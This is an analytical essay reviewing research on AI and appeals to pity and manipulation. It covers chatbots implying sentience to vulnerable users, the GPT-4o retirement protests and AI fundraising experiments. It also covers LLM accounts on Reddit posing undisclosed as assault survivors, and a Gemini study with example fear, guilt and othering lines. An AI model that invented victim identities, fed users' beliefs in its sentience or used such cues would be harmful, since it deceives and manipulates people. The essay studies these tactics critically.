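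Deleting the earlier conversation barely changed how often the chatbots brought up themes of training, constraint and replacement, and contradicting them had no detectable effect. The same themes appeared in a mock performance review. So the chatbots gave a fairly consistent account of how companies made them, but whether they told it as a technical history or as a confession of misery depended on the questioner. A sympathetic user is more likely than a brisk one to receive a reply that arouses pity.

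Khadangi and colleagues do not claim that the models suffer. They also tried the procedure on Claude, which repeatedly declined the role and said it had no feelings. Training a chatbot on human writing therefore does not inevitably lead it to tell stories of a painful upbringing.

Outside the laboratory, these exchanges can go on for months. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them members of a support group. An LLM labelled 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient (having feelings or consciousness). Such messages appeared in all but one person's logs.

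The 21.2% is a rough figure. The category covers any implied emotion, so it included the line "I believe in you, with every ounce of my soul", which another reader might treat as a figure of speech. In a sample of messages covering all the study's categories, the LLM's labels matched those of the majority of human readers 78% of the time. The researchers looked for people whom chatbots had harmed, so the figure does not show how often an ordinary user receives such messages.

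After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience within the next three messages. It was 2.3 times more likely to do so after a user treated it as a person. This would be expected if chatbots tend to confirm what users believe, but a conversation that was already about love or consciousness would also contain more of both kinds of message.

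Many of the 19 participants feared that a company would erase their chatbot, which they believed was conscious, and they devised rituals and coded messages to preserve it. Moore and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that this fear fed delusions about AI developers. One participant, who later died by suicide, believed that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die. This participant's reaction resembles anger in Aristotle's sense, felt on behalf of a program.

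### The protests over GPT-4o

Most of the conversations in which Moore and colleagues could identify the model were with OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and within hours users were protesting under the hashtag #keep4o. The company brought GPT-4o back within days, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

Many users mourned GPT-4o, although nobody is known to have designed it to plead for its survival. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) takes its title from one of their posts. Another user addressed the lost model by name and wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye", and a third told OpenAI's chief executive, "This feels cruel, Sam". The closest thing to a designed appeal was a eulogy that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write for itself during the launch of GPT-5 (Wu, 2026,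 *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

Lai's study covers 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Both figures include the 6% that did both. More than half of the posts fitted none of the study's categories. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and 28% came from the ten most active, so a few very upset people could have shaped the result.

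Wu collected far more, 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Among the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Among the 27,560 that made a demand, 46% wanted the company to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% wanted access to the model. Only 12% made a claim about rights and welfare. That category covers humans and users as well as AI, so even fewer can have asked for anything on the model's own behalf. These numbers are provisional because Wu had GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, sort the posts and has not finished checking the results.

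Lai also found that anger over lost choice was largely separate from attachment. Of the posts that called the change "forced" or "imposed", 52% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about lost choice. But they were no more likely to mention friendship or loss. Only 31 posts used such strong words, so the 52% could easily be too high or too low.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes the protests as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational assessment of what the new model could do. That is too simple, because in the two larger counts many people complained as customers. The paper also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' feelings can lead them to oppose its removal. This could happen even if the model never pleaded and the company never intended it, because people will defend something that has been kind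 to them.

Much of the sorrow in the posts was grief, or pain at one's own loss, rather than pity. "I lost my digital friend" is about the writer's loss. "Please, don't kill the only model" comes closer to pity because it describes something bad happening to the model, although its writer may mostly have wanted to keep it. If Aristotle was right that we pity acquaintances more than those closest to us, the most devoted users of GPT-4o may have felt less pity for it than a stranger felt for Nao.

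### Whether pity requires a belief that the machine suffers

A chatbot can easily meet two of Aristotle's conditions for pity. A helpful assistant seems to deserve better than deletion, and people can readily imagine themselves in its place. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), 35 participants whose chatbot had a human identity said they would comfort it because they had put themselves in its position. Another common reason was that its display of emotion had aroused their sympathy.

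It is less clear whether a user must also believe that the chatbot suffers, or whether the appearance of suffering is enough. Horstmann and colleagues favour an explanation that needs only the appearance. They rely on the media equation, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's theory that people apply social rules to machines without thinking, because for thousands of years only other humans showed rich social behaviour. They also cite an experiment in which a video of someone torturing a toy dinosaur robot raised viewers' physiological arousal and made them feel concern for the robot. Presumably few viewers would have said that the toy was in pain.

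Someone who thinks that pity requires belief could answer that people half-believe in the pain for a moment, then correct themselves. Nobody asked Nao's listeners whether they thought it could be afraid, so their answers fit either view. An experimenter could ask listeners this just before the plea, then check whether those who were certain that robots feel nothing felt less sorry for the robot.

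Caring for a machine may also lead people to believe that it has needs. Sherry Turkle, who studied children with electronic pets such as the Tamagotchi, argued that people become attached to machines that seem to need looking after, and that looking after these machines makes them seem more alive. On her account, a user who at first reassures a chatbot out of politeness may come to believe that it needed reassurance.

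Believing that a machine is conscious probably affects what people do more than what they feel. The people who heard Nao's plea gave up almost nothing by leaving the robot on. Some people in the Stanford logs were convinced that their chatbots were conscious and built much of their lives around protecting them. The comparison is loose, because those people had also talked to their chatbots for months and many were unwell, but it suggests that an appeal to pity becomes much more dangerous once a user believes the machine is conscious.

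### Whether to stop chatbots from pleading

Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots should not misrepresent themselves as sentient or express romantic or platonic interest in users. If chatbots cannot suffer, pity for them never suits the situation, so a company that deliberately arouses it is manipulating its customers under Noggle's test. Users spend time on the chatbot and worry about it, while the company gains a product that people will campaign to keep. Khadangi and colleagues are particularly concerned about chatbots that offer mental health support while describing themselves as punished, ashamed and replaceable, because vulnerable users may respond to them as fellow sufferers.

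The opposing argument is that nobody knows whether some AI systems have, or will have, interests of their own. If one did suffer, its complaints might be among the few outward signs, and training it not to complain would hide them. A company would have a motive to do this, since customers might object if it deleted something that could suffer. A system's denial would not settle the question either, because Claude's statement that it has no feelings is as much a product of training as Gemini's account of a chaotic childhood.

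The two sides mainly disagree about whether a chatbot's statements about itself are evidence of anything. The therapy sessions suggest that the emotional part of those statements is weak evidence, because a change in the questioner's manner could remove it. The themes that remained after every change are more interesting, but companies do train, test and replace these models, so a model could describe this accurately without minding it.

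*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) looks for a link between language models' words and their internal states. Its main finding is that models do not report pain states that researchers inject into them. The paper also tests the models' choices. In one test, the model must press one of two buttons. One would relieve its pain but permanently delete the user's poems and photos of their children, and the other does nothing. The main finding weakens the case for treating a chatbot's complaints as testimony. It does not show that the model feels nothing, because the injected state may not have been pain, or the model may be unable to report its internal states.

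The case for stopping the pleas is stronger for products already on the market, because there is documented harm to some users but no documented suffering by chatbots. A company could train a model to stop pleading without destroying evidence of possible suffering if it kept a version from before that training and let outside researchers study its choices and internal activity. People who worry about silencing AI systems would then have to check that the company actually gave researchers access.

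## Appeals to pity for other people, by AI fundraisers and invented victims

The hungry children in a charity's appeal are real, whereas a user who pities a chatbot may be pitying something that has no feelings. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI system was better at raising money for children than professional fundraisers.

The people were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm whose Save the Children team had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers paid them £140 an hour and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The AI system was Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's LLMs. Participants exchanged typed messages with a canvasser or with Claude for about ten minutes, and nobody told them which it was. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. A control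 group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic instead.

In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.4p more on average than the control group, and people who had talked to Claude gave 17.2p more. This is the basis for the abstract's claim that AI was "nearly 3x more effective". That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anything from zero to 12.8p. The 10.8p gap between Claude and the canvassers is more certain, with a plausible range of 6.4p to 15.1p. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with Claude, and its donors gave about 13p more each.

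The contest favoured Claude because the canvassers had to type and so could not use gesture, tone or dress to arouse pity. The researchers had also disabled copying and pasting, and the canvassers could not type while they waited for a reply. The canvassers presumably raised most of their £824,297 in other ways. In September 2026, typically four and a half months after the conversation, the researchers offered the participants another £1 bonus and could no longer detect any difference in what they gave.

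### Pity, facts or sheer volume

The experiment cannot show whether pity raised the money. The researchers told Claude to use only one strategy, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves, and did not test a version in which it tried to make people feel sorry for a child.

Participants rated their conversations on seven ways of persuading, one of which was arousing emotion. Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, including emotion, but its lead was largest on helping people plan how they would act (15 points out of 100), leading them through growing commitments (12.6) and giving facts about impact (10.3). Participants also found Claude more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. Someone who has enjoyed a conversation may give it high marks for everything, so these ratings are poor evidence about any one cause.

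Facts and pity are also hard to separate in a charity appeal. A sentence about what a pound buys for a malnourished child gives a fact about the charity and also makes the reader think of the child. Outsiders could learn more by reading the conversations, but the UK AI Security Institute, which supported the work, does not allow researchers to share transcripts. Apart from 24 examples, the researchers have released only measurements taken from the transcripts.

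Another possible explanation is the volume of argument. The evidence for it comes from three experiments on opinions in the same paper by Hackenburg and colleagues. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the pension age, on a 100-point scale. They rated it again after talking for about 14 minutes with someone who argued for the policy. The researchers told the AI systems to rely on information, which a 2025 study of political persuasion by the same first author had found most effective.

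| Human persuaders | Who they were | Opinion change, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
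| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

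An AI system's messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. People rated its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower, and how well they felt understood about 7 points lower. The limit changed both length and speed, so either may have mattered. But the number of claims also predicted most of the differences in persuasiveness between the groups of humans and AI systems. For opinions about policy, volume of information is the best-supported explanation.

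In Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, a short account of the project for a science foundation, Hackenburg mentions the donations and then attributes the AI's advantage to the speed and quantity of its facts. He adds that the gap disappeared at human speed, but that result was for opinions about policy. Nobody slowed Claude down in the donation experiment.

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), humans and GPT-4.5 wrote social media posts for cancer charities, with a limit of 280 characters. Each participant read six posts and could divide a bonus of 10 cents between the charities and themselves. In both experiments, each with about 650 Americans, the posts by GPT-4.5 raised slightly more than those by humans.

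GPT-4.5 cannot have won by writing more. The instructions allowed all the writers to use "emotionally engaging language", and GPT-4.5 may have been better at arousing pity. Caffier and colleagues did not vary the emotion, though, so it may instead have won by writing clearer posts. Their human writers were students and graduates in the behavioural sciences in one experiment and paid members of the public in the other, so professional fundraisers might have done better.

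### Telling an AI system to arouse emotion

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment conducted in March 2026 with 9,950 British adults. Most of them talked to an LLM that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition without revealing this aim. The petitions concerned causes such as child poverty, the treatment of mother pigs on farms, and the ban on work for people seeking asylum. Save the Children sponsored the child poverty petition.

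The researchers gave the LLMs one of eight instructions. The emotional one told the LLM to arouse empathy and moral outrage by using vivid imagery, talking about injustice, and having the participant imagine the situation from the victims' point of view. Others asked for facts about the issue, facts about what one person's action achieves, a concrete plan for acting, or a series of growing commitments. One let the LLM combine all the methods as it saw fit.

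All eight instructions raised the share of people who signed, by between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. The combined instruction did best (23.7), followed by concrete plans (21.2) and growing commitments (20.6), and facts about the issue did worst (16.2). The emotional instruction fell between facts and growing commitments, so it gained at most about four points over plain facts. Yet it seems to have aroused emotion, since participants' ratings show that the instructions mostly produced the intended thoughts and feelings.

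Participants could also direct 25p to the petition's sponsor, to the charity evaluator GiveWell or to neither. The eight instructions together raised the share who chose the sponsor by 6.1 percentage points. This overall figure does not show whether emotional appeals increased donations more than signatures.

This is the most direct evidence available on emotional appeals by AI for other people's benefit, and it shows no special advantage for emotion. But it doesn't show that emotion was useless. An LLM that discusses child poverty will probably arouse some pity whatever its instructions, just as Claude scored higher than the canvassers on emotion when it was instructed to stick to facts about impact. The emotional instruction also mixed pity with anger at injustice, and the two may not work equally well for pigs and for asylum seekers. The conversations also had most of their effect on people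 who already supported the cause, who may have felt enough pity beforehand and only needed to be asked to sign.

### One victim or many

Human fundraisers have long preferred to show one child rather than a table of figures. This fits Aristotle's point about putting a disaster before people's eyes, since a child is easier to picture than a total. Psychologists call the supposed advantage of showing one person the identified-victim effect.

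A named child's story gives people information that a statistic doesn't. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tried to remove this difference. They found that people cared more about a victim who had already been chosen than about one who had not, even when they learned nothing personal about the victim. This suggests that knowing there is a particular victim is enough to increase pity.

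In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) then taught people about the inconsistency. Those who understood it gave less to identified victims but no more to statistical ones, so the charity raised less overall. The researchers concluded that careful thought reduces sympathy for identified victims without increasing it for statistical ones. If so, ten minutes of facts about impact should have made Claude's listeners less responsive to pity, and something else would have to explain their generosity.

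Later studies have weakened the evidence for the whole finding. According to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, Maier and colleagues repeated the 2007 study in 2024 and found no identified-victim effect. They estimated that whether the victim was identifiable accounted for at most 0.3% of the variation between people. A repeat of a related experiment, with 2,003 Americans, also found that people were no more willing to help a single identified victim than a single unidentified one. When researchers reanalysed the older studies and allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average effect was close to zero.

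Pity may still raise money despite these failures, since a reader can feel as sorry for "a girl of seven" as for a girl with a name and a photograph. An LLM can write a different named victim for every reader at almost no cost, but this is less worrying if a name adds so little, because the names would not help a dishonest charity much. The studies of human fundraising did not test a victim who joins the conversation and argues with the reader, so their results do not show how well that would work.

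### The accounts on r/changemyview

Such victims appeared on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. Members post opinions for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted replies by LLMs there from accounts that looked human, without telling anyone.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a withdrawn draft by researchers who have not been publicly identified, describes the method. For each opinion, LLMs wrote 16 replies, another LLM chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each opinion to one of three versions of this process. In the generic version, the LLMs saw only the member's post. In the personalised version, they also saw the member's gender,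 age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another LLM had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. For the third version, the researchers trained a model on past replies that had won deltas.

They reported that personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and those by the specially trained model 9%. Human replies won one about 3% of the time. The personalised and generic rates are too close to tell apart, so knowing the member's background seems to have added little.

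The comparison with humans is weaker than it appears in the draft. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because members had deleted the rest, and members who delete their posts may differ from those who don't. The AI accounts also posted the best of 16 replies, whereas human members post the first one they write. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or one delta for every 13 comments. This rate is lower than the draft's, probably because the totals include later comments in the same discussions and comments on deleted posts.

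The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. Members objected that nobody had asked for their consent, that the accounts had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, and that a program had profiled them. Ho (2025) reports that Reddit called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment". Reddit banned the accounts. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the company also made "formal legal demands" against the researchers.

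The researchers then abandoned the study and removed the draft because of the outcry over ethics, not because of any error found in the figures, which no journal had reviewed. The University of Zurich's ethics committee had approved the study. The study's leader later received a formal warning, and the committee moved towards stricter reviews.

### A survivor who does not exist

People were angriest about the identities the accounts claimed. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports a moderator's statement that the accounts had written things like "I am a sexual assault survivor". The draft states that a researcher checked every comment for harmful or unethical content before posting it, so the researchers either missed these claims or didn't think they were harmful.

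Invented testimony arouses pity, carries authority and discourages doubt. When the volunteer in the eviction case tells a neighbour about Ana Reyes's broken hip, the neighbour can ask for evidence without hurting the volunteer. If the message comes from an account that claims to be Ms Reyes, it arouses pity because the speaker appears to be the person who suffered. It also carries authority, because she would know what happened on the stairs and the neighbour does not. Asking for evidence then seems cruel, because it suggests to an injured woman that she is lying.

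People also find it harder to reply that the sufferer brought it on herself. Few would say that to someone who reports that she has been raped, and most would think badly of anyone who did. People may therefore pity the victim in a false story without asking whether the suffering happened or whether it was deserved, the two questions that normally limit pity. Such testimony is manipulative by Noggle's test, even when the argument attached to it is sound, because the speaker arouses pity for a person who does not exist.

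The comments only partly fit this account. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* describes an account that posed as a male rape victim and played down the trauma of his assault. A man who plays down his suffering is hardly asking for pity. He is using his experience to claim that he knows better than his opponent. Other accounts posed as a domestic violence counsellor and as a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. Both personas had authority on their subject, but neither claimed to be a victim.

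Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used an LLM to label the 1,532 AI comments that the moderators later released. In 43%, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or a past trauma. About 65% appealed to invented personal experience, and 75% cited outside sources such as studies or laws. Most human members who write counter-arguments claim no authority. About 20% of the AI comments used emotion in place of analysis. That figure excludes emotional language attached to a sound argument, and the people who checked the labels tended to count more.

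None of these categories separately counts claims to have suffered, so the number of invented victims is unknown. Judging by the percentages, most comments combined a made-up life with citations and ordinary disagreement. A member who awarded a delta may have responded to any of these three elements.

The experiment cannot separate them either. The researchers randomised what the LLMs knew about the member and how the LLMs had been trained, but not whether they posed as somebody. The released comments do not show which version produced which comment, and Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare their labels with the deltas. Someone could check the archived discussions to see whether comments by supposed victims won more deltas than comments by supposed professionals. But the LLMs presumably posed as victims mostly on painful subjects, and members may be more or less willing to change their minds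 about those than about, say, teachers' pay.

The delta is also an awkward measure of the effect of testimony, because it is a public reply to the person who made the argument. If it feels cruel to doubt a survivor, it may also feel cruel to refuse one a delta, so some members may have given the award out of kindness without changing their opinion. The Reddit data thus support the modest claim that LLMs readily invent experiences to win an argument and that members of a busy forum do not notice. According to *Can AI Change Your View?*, no member voiced a suspicion in four months that AI had written the comments.

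The testimony does harm whether or not it changed anyone's opinion. One commentator quoted by Retraction Watch asked whether members would still trust that they were not arguing with bots. If members lose that trust, people who really have survived an assault lose most, because they usually have only their word to offer a forum of strangers.

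## A chatbot instructed to use fear, guilt and blame

Hackenburg and colleagues told LLMs to arouse empathy in people who might sign a petition for a good cause. Researchers at Google DeepMind instead told Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's LLMs, to use tactics such as frightening people, making them feel guilty and blaming other groups. They then measured whether the 10,101 participants, who lived in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, changed their minds or gave up money. King (2026) announced the results for the company in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*.

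The researchers separately measured propensity, which is how often the chatbot's replies contain manipulative cues, and efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or actions change compared with a control group. A chatbot could score high on one and low on the other, for example by using manipulative cues often but with little effect. Enforcing the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation requires evidence about both.

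### Three groups and three subjects

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group talked to Gemini after it was told to argue for a position and use manipulative cues. Another talked to Gemini when it had only the position to argue for, as a hidden goal. The third read cards with half a dozen short arguments for the same position. The results therefore show the chatbot's advantage over written arguments, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues compared theirs with a chat about a neutral topic.

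The experiments covered policy, finance and health. In the policy experiments, each person discussed one of three policies from their own country, such as high-speed rail in Britain, work requirements for public health insurance in the United States, or cash payments to replace farm subsidies in India. In the finance experiments, people believed they were trying out an investment platform and divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they compared a stronger and a gentler food supplement for sleep, digestion or inflammation. The researchers had invented the funds and the supplements.

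Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after using the chatbot or cards. The researchers counted a belief as flipped if it crossed 50 to the side the chatbot or cards argued for. They counted it as strengthened if the person already leaned that way, or was exactly neutral, and moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The two measures were not equally demanding, since a move from 49 to 51 counted as a flip, while someone who started at 60 had to reach 80 for their belief to count as strengthened.

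Each experiment ended with one request that cost nothing and one that cost part of a bonus:

- In policy, people could sign a petition, then give some of a £3 bonus (or $3 or ₹180) to a campaign group.
- In finance, they could ask to talk to a professional adviser, then stake an extra bonus, £1 in Britain, on the investment they had chosen.
- In health, they could ask to consult a health adviser, then give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement lasting three to seven days.

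The campaign groups did not exist and nobody invested anything, but the participants believed otherwise when they decided.

### Eight cues and a program to count them

The researchers took eight cues from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), which lists ways that AI systems persuade and describes that list as only a starting point. Experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics helped them choose the cues that most threaten a person's ability to decide freely. In the invented examples below, a chatbot argues that the police should use live facial recognition cameras, one of the policies in both the British and American experiments.

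1. Appeal to fear, which exaggerates a real danger or makes one up: "Without these cameras, your children will not get home safely."
2. Appeal to guilt: "If you oppose this, the next victim is on your conscience."
3. Othering and maligning, which gives an out-group bad qualities or unfairly blames it: "Only people who side with criminals object."
4. Doubt in one's environment, which undermines trust in other people or in institutions: "The newspapers know that the cameras work and won't print it."
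5. Doubt in one's perception: "You think your street is safe, but you have never been good at judging that."
6. False promises: "Once the cameras are up, nobody will ever rob you again."
7. Social conformity pressure: "Everyone else in your town has accepted this."
8. False urgency or scarcity: "You must decide today or the chance is gone."

The list of cues does not include pity, and the closest cue to it is guilt. The cue "othering and maligning" is closer to anger than to indignation in Aristotle's sense. Appeals to fear are defined more narrowly than in everyday use, excluding accurate warnings about real dangers, so the results don't cover honest attempts to alarm people.

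An LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade text, read every reply from the policy conversations and recorded the cues in it. When the researchers checked the judge against outside experts, it was right about 95% of the time on clear examples. They then took harder cases from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and had two people label each one. The judge matched these human labels only 57% of the time.

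Experts who looked at a small sample of these hard cases agreed with the judge slightly more than with the ordinary readers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.15 with the judge and about 0 with the readers. The researchers count this in the judge's favour, but it seems at least as much a sign that people can't agree on when a strong argument becomes manipulative.

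Gemini used at least one of the eight cues in 30.3% of its replies when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a position to argue for. Fear, blaming an out-group and guilt were the most common cues in both conditions. A chatbot that is only trying to win an argument will therefore sometimes exaggerate a danger without being told to.

The researchers also ran conversations between Gemini and other LLMs playing the participants, and the rates were 64.5% and 22.3%. When Gemini only had to help the simulated person decide, with no position to defend, the rate was 1.9%, so having a side to argue for raised it more than tenfold. The researchers think the rates were higher than with real people because simulated participants behave differently. Another possible reason is that the researchers could give Gemini harsher instructions when no real person would read its replies.

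### Whether the manipulation helped

The table gives the share of people who did each thing, calculated from counts in the study's appendices, and the odds ratios for each chatbot compared with the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Told to manipulate | Odds ratio, hidden goal | Odds ratio, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39 | 1.46 |
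| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 | 2.10 |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.25 | 1.34 |
| Policy: gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53 | 4.76 |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 | 3.44 |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38 | 1.52 |
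| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73 | 1.04 |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 | 1.42 |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02 | 1.16 |

In policy and finance, both versions of the chatbot changed beliefs more than the cards did. They also persuaded more people to sign a petition and to stake a bonus. The differences in donations and in requests for an adviser were too small to distinguish from chance.

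People were randomly assigned to one of the two chatbots, so the best test of manipulation is to compare the chatbots directly. The chatbot told to manipulate did better in three of the twelve comparisons. It was better at strengthening beliefs in finance, and at both strengthening and flipping them in health. It had no detectable advantage on any of the six actions. In policy, the only subject in which anyone counted cues, the instruction more than tripled the share of replies with a cue, but only 3 percentage points more people flipped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With groups of this size, the study could also have missed a real advantage of several points.

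Even in health, emotion may not explain the difference. Participants rated the chatbot with a hidden goal 2.8 out of 5 for knowledge and 2.7 for helpfulness, and complained that it repeated itself. They rated the one told to manipulate 3.3 and 3.2. That instruction may have made Gemini livelier on a subject where, the researchers suspect, its safety training kept it close to the facts it had been given. Without a count of cues in the health conversations, there is no way to tell whether the chatbot told to manipulate frightened people more or was just less boring.

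The study also counts any change of mind as efficacy, whether or not a manipulative cue caused it. A person who supports high-speed rail after hearing a sound argument about pollution counts the same as one who supports it because of invented fears. The chatbot with a hidden goal mostly avoided the cues but changed views on policy about as much as the one instructed to use them, so much of the measured manipulative efficacy was probably ordinary persuasion. Training a model to avoid the eight cues would therefore lower its propensity but might barely reduce its influence on people.

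The petition results need similar caution. People saw a petition that matched their final view, and a signature counted only if it supported the chatbot's side. The number of signatures would therefore rise if more people ended up on that side, even if nobody became more willing to sign. This effect accounts for more than half of the rise in signatures, assuming everyone who started on the chatbot's side stayed there.

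### Finance, health and three countries

The odds ratios depend partly on how persuasive the cards were. By this measure, Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health, and King also describes it as least effective in health. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group, and one reviewer reported falling asleep within fifteen minutes of taking a tablet. After reading cards like these, 58% of people strengthened their existing preference, compared with 17% of those who read the finance cards. After talking to the manipulative chatbot, 59% did so in health and 49% in finance. People who talked to the chatbot were therefore at least as likely to strengthen their preference in health as in finance, but in health the cards alone had nearly the same effect.

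The researchers suggest that the finance result may also have occurred because people could ask the chatbot about details that a card could not explain. A chatbot would offer that benefit with or without manipulation.

Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other much less often. On policy and health, Indians were more likely to agree to the requests, including those that cost money, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their beliefs about policy and to donate.

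These comparisons show how often people in each country changed or agreed, but not how much of this was due to the chatbot. People in one country may be more willing to agree to a researcher's request. The policies also differed, and a British participant who would not change their mind about tax breaks for private schools might have been open to persuasion about Indian farm subsidies. The researchers' advice to test a model in each country where people will use it is still sensible, because the results show that agreement with the chatbot's side and willingness to act can vary separately.

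### What went with success and failure

For each policy conversation, the researchers checked which cues appeared and whether the person then moved towards the chatbot's position. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when Gemini blamed an out-group or raised doubts about the person's surroundings.

The results on action are less clear. The researchers' summary links fear and guilt to less action and less change in belief, but links blame and doubt only to belief. So these results are not good evidence that any of the cues made people act.

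All of these results are correlations. The researchers randomly assigned the instruction to manipulate, but Gemini chose which cue to use, when, and on whom. A correlation can therefore run in the opposite direction from a cue's actual effect, even if the numbers are correct. The researchers treated this part of the analysis as exploratory and did not adjust for the number of cues and outcomes they compared, so a few of the correlations may be due to chance. They also revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

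They also didn't ask participants whether they had felt afraid or guilty. The questions about the conversation covered things such as whether the chatbot was knowledgeable, balanced, repetitive or enjoyable. The evidence therefore doesn't cover the second of the five links from message to lasting change, the felt emotion.

### Why fear might go with failure

People may recognise an attempt to frighten them and resist it, as some of Jessie's users did when the program tried to keep them. The ratings support this explanation only slightly. In the policy conversations, the chatbot told to manipulate scored 3.5 out of 5 for being balanced, compared with 3.7 for the one with a hidden goal. It also scored slightly lower on whether its main priority was to help the person make the best decision. Both differences are below the usual threshold for a small effect, and people enjoyed the two conversations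 equally.

Most replies contained no cue, so those averages could hide a stronger reaction among people who received a blatant threat. But recognition cannot be the whole explanation, because blaming an out-group is hardly subtler than frightening someone, yet it was associated with success. Someone may resent being told to be afraid and still enjoy hearing the worst about people they already dislike, as readers of hostile social media posts seem to.

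Another explanation comes from research on fear appeals in public health, where campaigners have long warned people about disease and dangerous driving. The best-known theory in this field is Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, which *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes as a balance between two perceptions:

- Perceived threat depends on how severe the harm is and how likely the person thinks it is to happen to them.
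- Perceived efficacy depends on whether the recommended action would work and whether the person feels able to do it.

People who see little threat have no reason to act. If they see a serious threat and a remedy they can manage, they accept the message and try to control the danger. If they see no workable remedy for a serious threat, they try to control their fear instead. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of drivers who persuade themselves that they can text safely. Other people avoid the subject, reject the message or play down the danger, according to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*. Aristotle noticed part of this when he wrote that fear needs some hope of escape.

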